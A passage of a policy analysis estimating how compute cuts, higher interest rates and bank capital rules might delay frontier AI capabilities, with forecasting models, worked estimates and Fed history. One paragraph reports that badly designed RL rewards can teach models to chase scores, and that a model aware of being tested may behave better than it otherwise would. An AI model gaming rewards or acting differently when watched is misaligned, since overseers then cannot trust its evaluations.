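| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, could have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

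Another drawback is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. For example, they could change how they lower the learning rate near the end of pretraining, or measure the loss on text in an unfamiliar format. They would lose no sales, because customers don't pay for a low loss. To look worse on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse model or lie about the results, and an auditor might catch the lie.

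Kaplan also objects on safety grounds. If a limit covered only pretraining, developers would put more effort into RL on smaller and cheaper base models, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments (simulated tasks with rewards), and a badly designed reward in just one can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest base model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has the strongest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its good behavior.

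The same worry applies to financial tools. A developer that can't afford a larger pretraining run may also turn to a small base model and a lot of RL. Less money could then slow capability growth but make the models harder to trust.

### How compute turns into capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate directly how slower growth in compute would affect capability. Their model has two equations:

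Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is METR's time horizon, C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Doubling A lengthens the horizon as much as doubling C does. The second equation describes how algorithms improve. E is experimental compute, which researchers use to try out new ideas, and a positive β means ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the percentage growth of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. As A rises, this fraction shrinks unless E rises too. Algorithms can therefore keep improving at a steady percentage rate only if experimental compute keeps growing, and in the long run:

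growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Slower growth in compute thus holds back capability by slowing both the growth of training runs and researchers' progress on algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's research compute. They also note that compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Together, these imply that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute's growth rate halved, the horizon would take 14 months to double instead of 7.

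The two channels, compute and algorithmic progress, seem to matter about equally. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, a little over threefold a year, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same and only the amount of compute changes, so their model predicts a straight line when compute and the horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales. A single slope for both families explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences in level between models and tests. This rose to 95 percent after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. The line flattens somewhat at the top, and the researchers don't regard two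 families as decisive.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this projection, AI that completes month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80 percent milestone is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them must happen after growth slows. The delays are long because OpenAI's compute, though still rising, falls further behind the old trend each year, whereas a small, one-time cut would cause much less delay.

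The model treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. This rules out a very important possibility, a "software-only singularity," in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on the same hardware. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers as a second input. If the supply of researchers slows along with compute, the result stays the same. If it keeps growing, algorithmic progress slows less, and AI systems capable of doing research could expand that supply very quickly.

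### Progress without more compute

Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer that lost half its training compute could make up the loss in less than five months through better algorithms alone. If the compute needed fell 3.5-fold a year instead, this would take between six and seven months.

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. As research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10²⁶ operations. But compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, RL and the production of synthetic training data all use it. Both statements are compatible with the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which better algorithms account for much of the progress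 but finding them depends on experiments. It is still disputed whether algorithms would keep improving at the same pace if compute grew more slowly. Past trends can't easily settle this, because compute has grown at the same time as algorithms have improved.

OpenAI's loss data might suggest that software progress is outpacing growth in compute. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis of 13 models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, seven times faster. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, would suggest a slowdown. AI systems that write code and run experiments could have caused the acceleration.

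gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and spare compute within a few months. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though the models became far more capable. If gw is right, the rapid fall is partly a catch-up that can't continue at the same speed.

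The capability indices did not speed up as much in 2026, which is another reason not to read too much into the loss data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis about this gap, which is that models differ in how well they use a longer output to work through a problem. Over a longer period, capability growth has clearly accelerated. The research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures since 2023. The acceleration seems to have come from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. These models were an improvement in method, but developers still needed compute to train and run them.

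*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes algorithmic improvements that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. As a made-up example, one technique might let a small run use 10 percent less compute but make a very large run four times as efficient. A developer with less compute would then also get less out of its algorithms. Davidson expects this to slow software-driven progress only slightly, but it is still a reason to doubt that algorithmic progress would continue at full speed after a deep cut.

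### What a six-week delay does

For comparison, Anthropic decided to postpone its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put this postponement into its model of AI progress. The group estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which it says is probably a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

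This is because Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas with the models and chips they already have, and the run that starts in January can include whatever they learn in the meantime. The new model arrives later but is somewhat better than it would have been without the delay. Anthropic's main loss is the help the new model would have given its researchers during those weeks.

Waiting periods have a larger effect in the same model. Amodei has proposed that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Because the wait recurs with each one, its effects can add up, whereas Anthropic postponed one run. Lifland projects that the proposal would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay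 ASI by only 126 days*, also used the AI Futures model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months.

A financial tool might resemble either policy or neither. If higher borrowing costs made a developer start one large run six weeks late while its chips and researchers kept working, dangerous capabilities could be delayed by a few days. If higher borrowing costs left the developer with fewer chips, its experiments would suffer too, and the delay could be longer. Anthropic kept its chips, so the estimate of 2 to 3 days can't be used as a general conversion rate between money and time.

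### Where a cut would fall

A developer that loses compute chooses which activities to cut. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to publish audited accounts of how they use their compute. In their example disclosure, capability research and development takes 64 percent, serving customers 19 percent, safeguards that screen for misuse 4 percent, and other research, including safety, 4 percent, while 7 percent is idle. These figures are illustrative and not Anthropic's accounts, but Kaplan confirms part of this breakdown in 机器之心, describing experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as large uses of compute alongside the main pretraining runs.

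With this split, a developer that lost 10 percent of its compute could maintain frontier training by using idle chips and serving slightly fewer customers. But a company short of money needs the revenue from customers, so it might cut research instead. It could also cut safety research, which is a small item and earns nothing directly.

This choice affects the last link in the chain, from capability to risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. It assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, most heavily in the early years, lowers that chance to 51 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research improves on this by at most one percentage point. With an assumed starting risk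 of 25 percent, moving compute from customers to safety research lowers the risk to 14 percent. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how well safety research works, but they suggest that a financial tool that slightly delayed capability while taking compute from safety research could easily increase the risk.

### From a cut in compute to a delay

The evidence is good enough for a rough conversion. Take a 10 percent cut in total compute, and make these assumptions in both cases:

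- The cut hits every leading developer at once and lasts. If it hit only some of them, a rival could reach the milestone on time.
- Capability research starts with 64 percent of the compute, as in Larsen and Dean's example, and divides any loss evenly between training and experiments.
- Apart from the cut, compute grows 2.8-fold a year. This is the growth of 180 percent that ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, assumes for the next two years or so, "absent a market crash."

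In the high case, developers protect their customers and take all the lost compute from capability research. Algorithms also slow down along with compute, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. In the low case, only a quarter of the lost compute comes from capability research, and algorithms keep improving sixfold a year regardless. The quarter is a guess, since there are no data on how developers would respond. The delay in years is:

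delay = ln(1/k)/g

Here k is the share of capability-research compute that remains after the cut, and g is the rate at which developers make up the loss. In the high case, capability research loses 10 of its 64 points, so k is 0.844. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a lasting cut delays progress for as long as compute takes to grow back to where it would have been, so g is ln 2.8, or 1.03. The delay is therefore 0.165 years, or about 60 days.

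In the low case, capability research loses 2.5 of its 64 points, so k is 0.961. Growing compute and better algorithms both help to make up the loss, so g is ln 2.8 + ln 6, or 2.82. The delay is about 5 days. Other cuts give these results:

| Cut in total compute | Delay, low case | Delay, high case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | half a day | 6 days |
| 10 percent | 5 days | 60 days |
| 30 percent | 16 days | 7 months |

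The choice of where to cut explains more of the gap than the dispute over algorithms does. In the 10 percent example, that choice changes the delay by a factor of about 4, while the assumption about algorithms changes it by a factor of 2.7.

Neither case is a firm limit. A developer that took the whole cut from idle chips and the compute that serves customers would have no delay, and AI systems that sped up algorithmic research could also reduce the low figure. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, however, developers would need longer to make up the loss, and the high figure would rise from 60 days to about five months. The 60-day figure is probably somewhat too high, because it assumes that algorithmic progress adjusts to the cut immediately, while Whitfill and colleagues expect the adjustment to take months.

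Larsen and Dean's proposal provides a rough cross-check. They would cap capability research at 15 percent of a developer's compute from January 2027, and they estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI-driven progress, by about a year. A cut from 64 to 15 percent gives a delay of 17 months with the high-case value of g and 6 months with the low-case value, so their estimate falls in between.

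A cut in spending reduces total compute by a smaller percentage, because developers keep the chips they already own. If compute grows 2.8-fold in a year, a little over a third of the year-end total was there at the start. A 10 percent cut in the year's purchases would therefore leave total compute about 6 percent lower at the end of the year.

A tool that kept reducing compute growth would delay capability more than a single cut. Suppose that compute is 10 percent below its old path after one year, 19 percent after two and 27 percent after three, and that developers spread the loss evenly over all their activities. A milestone that was three years away would then arrive about four months late if algorithmic progress slows with compute, and six weeks late if it doesn't.

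Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. Even under the high-case assumptions, a single lasting cut would have to remove about 41 percent of the leading developers' total compute to gain one year.

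## Estimating what higher interest rates do

In the invented example above, each percentage point increase in the policy rate lowered the growth of AI compute by 2 percentage points. Nobody has measured the real figure. An analyst has to estimate it from what AI companies did in two rounds of rate rises, studies of how innovative companies in general respond, and how AI companies raise their money.

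### From the policy rate to a data center

A company that borrows for ten years pays roughly the yield on a ten-year government bond plus a spread, the extra return lenders want in case the company fails to repay. The central bank sets neither the yield nor the spread. The yield depends largely on the policy rate investors expect over the ten years, so a one-point rise they consider temporary moves it by much less than a point. Interest on floating-rate loans follows short-term rates, so companies with such loans pay nearly the whole rise within months.

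Higher rates also tend to lower share prices, especially for companies whose profits lie far in the future. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth $46 today to an investor who wants 8 percent a year, and $42, about 9 percent less, to one who wants 9 percent. The same profit two years away loses less than 2 percent of its value. Most of the profits investors hope for from AI developers are years away, so if rates rose, a developer selling shares to pay for computing would get noticeably less money for the same stake.

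Interest rates can also affect a company's hurdle rate, the return it requires before it approves a project. If a company raises its hurdle rate from 10 to 11 percent, it cancels only the projects it expected to return between 10 and 11 percent, so a data center with a forecast return of 30 percent still goes ahead.

Higher interest rates also have a weaker effect on AI hardware because it wears out or becomes obsolete quickly, which makes interest a smaller part of the cost of owning it. Suppose a chip loses 20 percent of its value each year and its owner wants a 10 percent return on the money tied up in it. Owning a dollar's worth of chips then costs 30 cents a year, and a one-point rise in the required return makes it 31 cents, or about 3 percent more. At the same 10 percent return, a dollar's worth of an office building that loses 2 percent a year costs 12 cents, and a one-point rise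 makes it 13 cents, or about 8 percent more.

### Why cash-rich companies respond less

In the Econbrowser post *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn explains the difference between rich and indebted companies with a diagram adapted from a 1988 paper by Steven Fazzari and colleagues. In his account, companies spend their own cash first because it is their cheapest source of funds, and borrow only when it runs out. As long as cash covers the whole investment plan, a change in bond yields has little effect on the plan. In theory cash has a cost too, since the company could buy government bonds with it, but a company that fears losing the AI race is unlikely to do that.

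The hyperscalers were in that position until recently. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up* that by September 2026 their capital spending was close to 100 percent of their operating cash flow, and higher for some. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, the bond manager Matt Brill (2026) expects their combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. Brill's firm may hold these companies' bonds, so he isn't a neutral forecaster.

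Even so, a one-point rise wouldn't cost them much at first. By Brill's figures, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle sold about $229 billion of bonds in the first eleven months of 2026. An extra percentage point of interest on that debt would cost $2.3 billion a year. Chinn cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $581 billion for hyperscaler investment in the United States alone in 2026, so the extra interest would be about 0.4 percent of a year's spending. But the companies would pay it every year, and it would grow as their debt grew.

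Suppose a smaller company that builds data centers and rents them to AI developers has borrowed $8 billion at 9 percent and earns $900 million a year before interest. It pays $720 million in interest, which leaves $180 million for its owners. If its loans have a floating rate, a one-point rise adds $80 million to the interest bill and cuts the owners' share by 44 percent. A company like this might well cancel its next building, and lenders might refuse to fund it anyway. After the September 2026 rate rise, The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* described new scrutiny of companies that borrow to buy data centers and chips, when investors were already becoming more skeptical.

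Higher interest rates would affect frontier developers inside profitable companies last. Google can pay for Gemini out of advertising revenue. xAI looks more exposed. The journalist Jason Ma reported in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (2026) that xAI's owner, SpaceX, sold $25 billion of bonds in the summer of 2026, and that by mid-July they traded at yields comparable to those of junk bonds. SpaceX had also just raised $86 billion by selling shares, which would protect it for a while, and Anthropic's $81 billion would do the same for Anthropic. OpenAI rents data centers from Oracle and others, so higher rates would affect it partly by raising the rent on new ones.

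This order depends on which developers have cash, not on whose models are dangerous. It also conflicts with the assumption, used to convert compute into delay, that a cut in compute hits every leading developer at once. An American rate rise would strain some developers' finances and barely affect others, and Chinese developers mostly borrow in another currency from other lenders.

### Two rounds of rate rises

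The Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations* page lists every change in the US policy rate up to December 2025, and the Federal Reserve (2026) lists this year's decisions on another of its sites. These are the main turning points:

| Date | Target range for the policy rate | |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2022 | 0.25–0.50% | first rise, from near zero |
| 15 December 2022 | 4.25–4.50% | seventh rise |
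| 27 July 2023 | 5.25–5.50% | eleventh rise and peak |
| 19 September 2024 | 4.75–5.00% | first cut |
| 11 December 2025 | 3.50–3.75% | sixth cut |
| 16 September 2026 | 3.75–4.00% | first rise since 2023 |

From March 2022 to July 2023, the policy rate rose by more than 5 percentage points. Business investment in the United States kept rising anyway, which Chinn calls a mystery of recent economic history in *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* (Econbrowser, 2026). The usual explanation is the AI boom, which took off after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while rates were still going up. *AI Boom*, a note by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compares office construction with data center construction. After 2022, office construction fell, as it normally does when rates rise, but data center construction did not. According to the note, the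 soaring share prices of the largest technology companies ultimately financed the data centers and made up for the higher policy rate. Remote work had also emptied many offices by then, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interest rates.

Jerome Powell, who chaired the Fed when it began cutting rates, didn't expect the cuts to matter much for AI either. On 29 October 2025, after a cut of 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point), he said that he didn't consider data center spending "especially interest-sensitive", because companies were building on a long-run view that the investment would pay, and that it was "not about 25 basis points here or there". The companies' results that week supported his view. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had made $78 billion of capital investments in one quarter, 89 percent more than a year earlier (Jason Ma, 2025, *Powell suggested tech giants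 fueling the AI boom and GDP hardly care*).

His successor, Kevin Warsh, took the opposite view a year later. At a press conference on 28 October 2026, he rejected the idea that AI investors expect such high returns that financing costs don't matter to them. "Interest rates get in the cracks," he said, and pointed to wider spreads on some assets as a sign that investors were becoming choosier. *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh's warning to AI investors* (Estrada, 2026) concludes that higher rates may not stop AI investment but can affect which projects get money and how much.

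The two chairs disagree less than it seems, since Powell was talking about small changes and Warsh was denying that the effect is zero. The policy rate was 3.75 to 4.00 percent on both occasions, but the companies had changed how they paid for their data centers. The five largest hyperscalers sold an average of $28 billion of US bonds a year from 2020 to 2024. They sold $121 billion in 2025 and were on course for far more in 2026.

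Chinn's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (Econbrowser, 9 November 2026) suggests that higher interest rates hadn't yet slowed AI investment. It splits American business investment into a part related to AI (computing equipment, software, data centers and power structures) and everything else, and plots both against the ten-year government yield. Investment in computing equipment and software kept growing through the third quarter of 2026, while the rest of business investment was below its recent peak. Chinn predicts that AI investment will become more sensitive to rates, "perhaps dramatically," as the hyperscalers borrow more.

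Bond sales give his prediction some support. In February 2026 investors ordered nearly $5 of hyperscaler bonds for every dollar on sale. By July they ordered less than $2, while orders for comparable corporate bonds fell by only about 50 cents per dollar on sale. In July Amazon had to offer about 0.2 percentage points of extra yield on its longest bonds to sell $25 billion of them. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default has also risen, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026). Brill finds that lenders to AI projects now prefer finished buildings to construction sites and want faster repayment and more collateral.

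But this evidence is only about lenders. Amazon paid the extra 0.2 percentage points and still raised its $25 billion. Higher rates will slow AI only if companies respond to worse terms by building less, and there is no sign yet that the largest ones have.

### Cause and effect run both ways

The AI boom itself raises interest rates, which makes the effect of rates on AI investment hard to estimate from this record. AI investment grew while rates rose by 5 percentage points, but that doesn't show that the effect of rates is about zero.

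Warsh gave borrowing for AI as one of three reasons why the ten-year yield had reached 5 percent in September 2026, along with a stronger economy and the war in Iran. Companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars compete with the US government and other borrowers for the same savings, which raises interest rates. Jonathan Hill of Barclays, quoted in BNN Bloomberg (2026), sees evidence of this in the bond market. Yields ordinarily rise in an inflation scare because investors want compensation for higher expected inflation. This time, most of the rise remained after subtracting expected inflation, as would happen if demand for capital had grown. The asset manager PIMCO considers the AI explanation overstated and attributes most of the rise to the war and a growing belief that Warsh would raise rates.

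Suppose, for example, that enthusiasm for AI would by itself raise investment by 20 percent, but the extra borrowing pushes interest rates up by one percentage point, which cuts investment by 5 percent. Investment then rises by about 14 percent instead of 20. An observer who sees only that rates and investment both rose may wrongly conclude that rates don't matter.

The Fed's response to AI also makes the effect of interest rates harder to estimate. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* that many officials at the Fed's October 2026 meeting observed that demand from the AI build-out was still raising the prices of technology goods. If that makes the Fed raise rates, rates will be highest when AI investment is strongest.

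Chinn's split between AI and other investment has a related problem. The AI boom also affects other investment, so the gap between the two doesn't just measure their different sensitivity to interest rates. Axios (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists found builders earn more than twice the gross margin on data centers that they earn on other projects, which has drawn workers and equipment away from them. So part of the weakness in other investment probably comes from AI and would exist at any interest rate.

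### Better evidence from other companies

One way around the problem is to look only at changes in rates that the state of the economy doesn't explain. Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann (2023) did this in *Monetary Policy and Innovation*. They took estimates of such surprise changes in US monetary policy and followed several measures of innovation for years after each one. For a surprise rise of one point they found:

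- Spending on research and development fell by about 1 to 3 percent over the next one to three years.
- Venture capital investment, which pays for young companies, fell by about 25 percent over the same period.
- Patenting in important technologies fell by up to 9 percent over two to four years.

The gap between the first two figures fits with how companies fund research. Established companies pay for most of it with their own cash, while startups need continued funding from outside investors.

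These results come from decades of ordinary innovation, and real surprises are usually much smaller than a percentage point, so the figures involve some scaling up. The effects Ma and Zimmermann find also take one to three years to appear, which is slow for a stopgap given how much AI has changed in the past year. This delay offsets some of the speed that supporters value in financial tools, since a central bank can change its rate at its next meeting.

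For *Why Isn't Business Investment More Sensitive to Interest Rates?* (2021), Steven Sharpe and Gustavo Suarez of the Federal Reserve added questions about interest rates and investment to a 2012 survey of American finance chiefs, and more than 500 answered. Only 8 percent said that their company would invest more if borrowing costs fell by one percentage point, and 68 percent said that no fall would make it invest more. Companies were a little more sensitive to increases, as 16 percent said that they would cut investment after a one-point rise. The most common explanations for not responding were that the company had plenty of cash and that rates were already low. Companies that didn't plan to borrow were less sensitive, and so were companies that expected fast revenue growth. The hyperscalers fitted both descriptions in 2023, but now fit only the second.

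Ma and Zimmermann find a clear effect, while most finance chiefs expect none. The results differ partly because the survey asked only about the company's own borrowing costs. A rise in the policy rate also weakens customers' demand and lowers share prices, and a finance chief who cuts a budget because sales are down wouldn't attribute the cut to interest rates. The survey was also done in 2012, when rates were near zero, so the answers may not apply to a rise from 4 percent.

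### Who pays when AI doesn't respond

If AI companies ignore a rate rise, other borrowers have to cut back more. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, told clients in November 2026 that AI demand was "largely beyond the Fed's reach." He reasoned that the Fed could offset it only by creating "near-recessionary conditions" among those who do respond. Lichtenberg identifies them as people with mortgages, car loans and credit card debt, and small businesses that borrow to pay their staff.

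This had already begun by the summer. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for July describe credit as easy for larger businesses but somewhat restrictive for many small businesses and households, and mortgage lending for home purchases as "depressed". The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), also from July, says that investment rose considerably in the first quarter while household consumption barely grew. Kuttner (2026) points out in *How Should the Federal Reserve Deal With the AI Bubble?* that real earnings had been falling for five months when the Fed raised rates in September.

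The five largest investors in data centers spent about $200 billion in 2024 and may spend close to $1 trillion by 2027, yet total private investment has stayed at roughly the same share of the American economy since 2018. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) attributes this partly to the shrinking share of housing, which high rates hold back. This is a very bad pattern for someone who wants to use rates to slow AI. Raising rates reduces homebuilding much more than data center construction, and by reducing other demand for money, workers and steel, it makes data centers slightly easier to build.

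### The earlier argument over bubbles

Central bankers have argued before about whether to raise interest rates to counter a bubble in share or house prices, even when controlling inflation didn't require it.

Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued against raising interest rates to deflate bubbles in a 2002 speech, *Asset-Price "Bubbles" and Monetary Policy*. His principle was to use the right tool for the job, which meant interest rates for inflation and employment, and bank supervision and regulation for financial stability. This is very close to the pairing of tools and targets that Mundell had recommended. Bernanke also doubted that a modest rise would affect a bubble, because people who expect huge gains don't mind paying slightly more to borrow. He thought a rise large enough to stop them would seriously harm everyone else. He had in mind the late 1920s, when the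 Fed raised rates to curb stock market speculation and helped bring on the Depression.

Jeremy Stein, another Fed governor, gave the best-known reply in 2013, in *Overheating in Credit Markets*. He conceded that monetary policy might not be quite the right tool. But he argued that supervisors can act only on the institutions and practices they know about and have power over, and that risky lending tends to move elsewhere. The interest rate applies to everyone who borrows, so it "gets in all of the cracks." Warsh's remark about AI echoes that phrase.

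The AI boom has many cracks of this kind. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei has estimated that the major hyperscalers may have some $1.65 trillion of obligations that don't appear as debt on their balance sheets. Interest rates influence the terms of new deals like these whether or not a regulator can find them. But Stein was worried about risky lending, which always involves a lender and an interest rate. A developer can train a dangerous AI model with cash instead of borrowing, and interest rates have the least influence on spending of that kind.

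Lars Svensson, a former deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, compared the costs and benefits of a higher policy rate in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Leaning Against the Wind* (2017). In his main case, keeping the rate 1 percentage point higher for a year raises unemployment by about half a percentage point at its peak. It also slows the growth of debt, which lowers the probability of a financial crisis by a fraction of a percentage point. The costs exceeded the benefits by a wide margin, and the result held up when he varied his assumptions. People often overlook one of these costs, which is that if a crisis still comes, it hits an economy that the higher rate has already weakened.

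An AI catastrophe could be far worse than a financial crisis, so Svensson's conclusion doesn't automatically apply to AI. His method still applies, but it requires an estimate of how much a one-percentage-point increase in interest rates reduces the probability of a catastrophe, and that estimate is missing for AI.

Sweden had already tried the policy. From mid-2010 to mid-2011 the Riksbank raised its rate from 0.25 to 2 percent. The economy was recovering strongly, and the bank was also worried about household debt and house prices. Svensson repeatedly voted for lower rates. Inflation then fell far below the 2 percent target and was close to zero by 2014, while unemployment stayed around 8 percent. Svensson argued that the policy had even increased the real burden of household debt, because wages and prices rose less than borrowers had expected when they took out their loans. The Riksbank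 cut its rate to zero in October 2014 and below zero in February 2015.

The reversal matters most for AI because a central bank that held rates too high for the sake of AI safety could also end up with inflation so low that it had to cut rates to almost zero. Data centers would then be cheaper to finance than if it had never kept rates high.

In *Opening remarks for the "AI and productivity across the economy" panel*, Fed governor Lisa Cook applied something like Bernanke's principle to AI, though to jobs rather than safety. She suggested in early 2026 that if AI raises unemployment, education and workforce policy may be better targeted than interest rates. When a reporter asked about the risks of AI itself in September, Warsh said more bluntly that those decisions were for "other parts of the government."

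### A one-point rise, worked through

Goldman's economists put AI investment at about $600 billion in 2026. The effect of a lasting one-point rise in the policy rate can be estimated by dividing this money by source. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that hyperscalers would fund about half of their spending through 2028 from their own cash flow. The estimate here assumes that the same share applies to AI investment as a whole, that established companies borrow another 40 percent, and that the last 10 percent comes from younger companies that rely on new money from investors. The 40/10 split is a guess.

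| Source of the money | Share of spending | Cut, low case | Cut, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own cash | 50% | 0% | 3% |
| Borrowing by established companies | 40% | 1% | 4% |
| New money for younger companies | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| All AI investment | 100% | 0.5% | 5.6% |

The low case follows Powell and the finance chiefs for spending funded from cash. For all other spending, it uses the bottom of Ma and Zimmermann's range for research spending. The high case uses the top of that range for spending funded from cash, and the fall in venture capital for younger companies. Calculating from a chip's yearly cost also gives the top of the range, if companies reduce their hardware in proportion.

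The 4 percent figure is scaled up from an estimate by Goldman economists that AI borrowing has raised other companies' borrowing costs by 0.05 percentage points and perhaps cut their investment by $10 billion. For a full point, the cut would be $200 billion, or about 4 percent of private investment outside AI. Scaling up a small and tentative estimate twentyfold is risky. Applying the result to the policy rate also overstates that rate's effect, because a one-point rise in it usually raises long-term borrowing costs by less than a point.

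So a one-point rise would cut AI investment by between $3 billion and $34 billion a year, with most of the cut coming only after a year or more. If purchases of compute fall in the same proportion, developers' total compute ends the year only about 0.3 to 3.6 percent lower, because they keep the chips they already own. Using the low and high cases from the earlier conversion of compute to delay, the smaller cut gives a delay of about four hours to two days, and the larger cut gives about two days to three weeks. In the earlier example, where compute grows by 180 percent a year, the rise would reduce that growth by 1 to 10 percentage points. A government that wanted a 20-point reduction would need to raise interest rates by 2 to 22 points.

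The range leaves out the possibility of a crash. AI share prices fell sharply in July 2026 without the Fed's involvement, and a rate rise during such a fall might end the boom. If a one-point rate rise added a 2 percent chance of a crash that halved AI investment, it would add one percentage point to the average cut in investment, which is twice the entire cut in the low case. Nobody knows the real probability. A policymaker who relied on this effect would be relying on a financial crisis, with the unemployment that Svensson's calculations include.

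Without a crash, the true delay is probably nearer the bottom of the range. Almost half of the high figure comes from younger companies that depend on investors, but when the first dangerous model appears depends on the leading developer that is slowed least. That developer is likely to have a profitable business behind it or to have just raised $80 billion.

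## Estimating what bank capital rules do

A rise in the policy rate affects nearly everyone who borrows, but a bank supervisor can make only data center loans more expensive by raising their risk weight. A capital rule therefore looks much better suited to targeting AI than the policy rate, but it applies only to banks, and most of the money for AI comes from elsewhere.

### A loan to a data center

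Take a $100 million loan to a company building a data center, with the same 10 percent requirement and full risk weight as in the earlier example. Shareholders provide $10 million, and depositors and other creditors provide $90 million. Suppose that the creditors want 4 percent a year and the shareholders want 12 percent. A bank can deduct interest from its taxable profit but not what it pays its shareholders. With a tax rate of 25 percent, it has to earn 16 percent on their money to give them 12. The money behind the loan costs:

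0.10 × 16% + 0.90 × 4% = 5.2%

If the supervisor raises the risk weight to 150 percent, the shareholders' part grows to $15 million and the cost becomes:

0.15 × 16% + 0.85 × 4% = 5.8%

A bank that passes all of this on raises the borrower's rate by 0.6 percentage points, or $600,000 a year.

That is probably too high, because a bank with more equity is safer and its shareholders should accept a lower return. In the limiting case that Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller described in 1958, the average return investors want depends only on the risk of the loan, not on how the bank divides the funding. Here that average is 4.8 percent, so shareholders would accept about 9.3 percent after the rule. The borrower's rate would then rise by only 0.07 percentage points, entirely because of tax. For real banks, the increase is somewhere between this figure and the earlier one.

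A supervisor could also set a much higher risk weight. With a 10 percent capital requirement, a risk weight of 1,000 percent would make shareholders fund the whole loan, at a cost of 16 percent, which would practically amount to a ban. In 2022 the Basel Committee agreed on a weight of 1,250 percent for bitcoin and similar assets.

But a bank can't charge more than the borrower would pay elsewhere. According to 虎嗅网's *消失”的万亿债务* (2026), the interest rate on loans secured by AI chips has fallen from 15 percent to 5.9 percent. When other lenders charge that little, a bank that adds 0.6 points may lose the customer.

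### Where the money comes from

No complete breakdown of AI finance for 2026 seems to exist, but there are recent figures for most of the parts.

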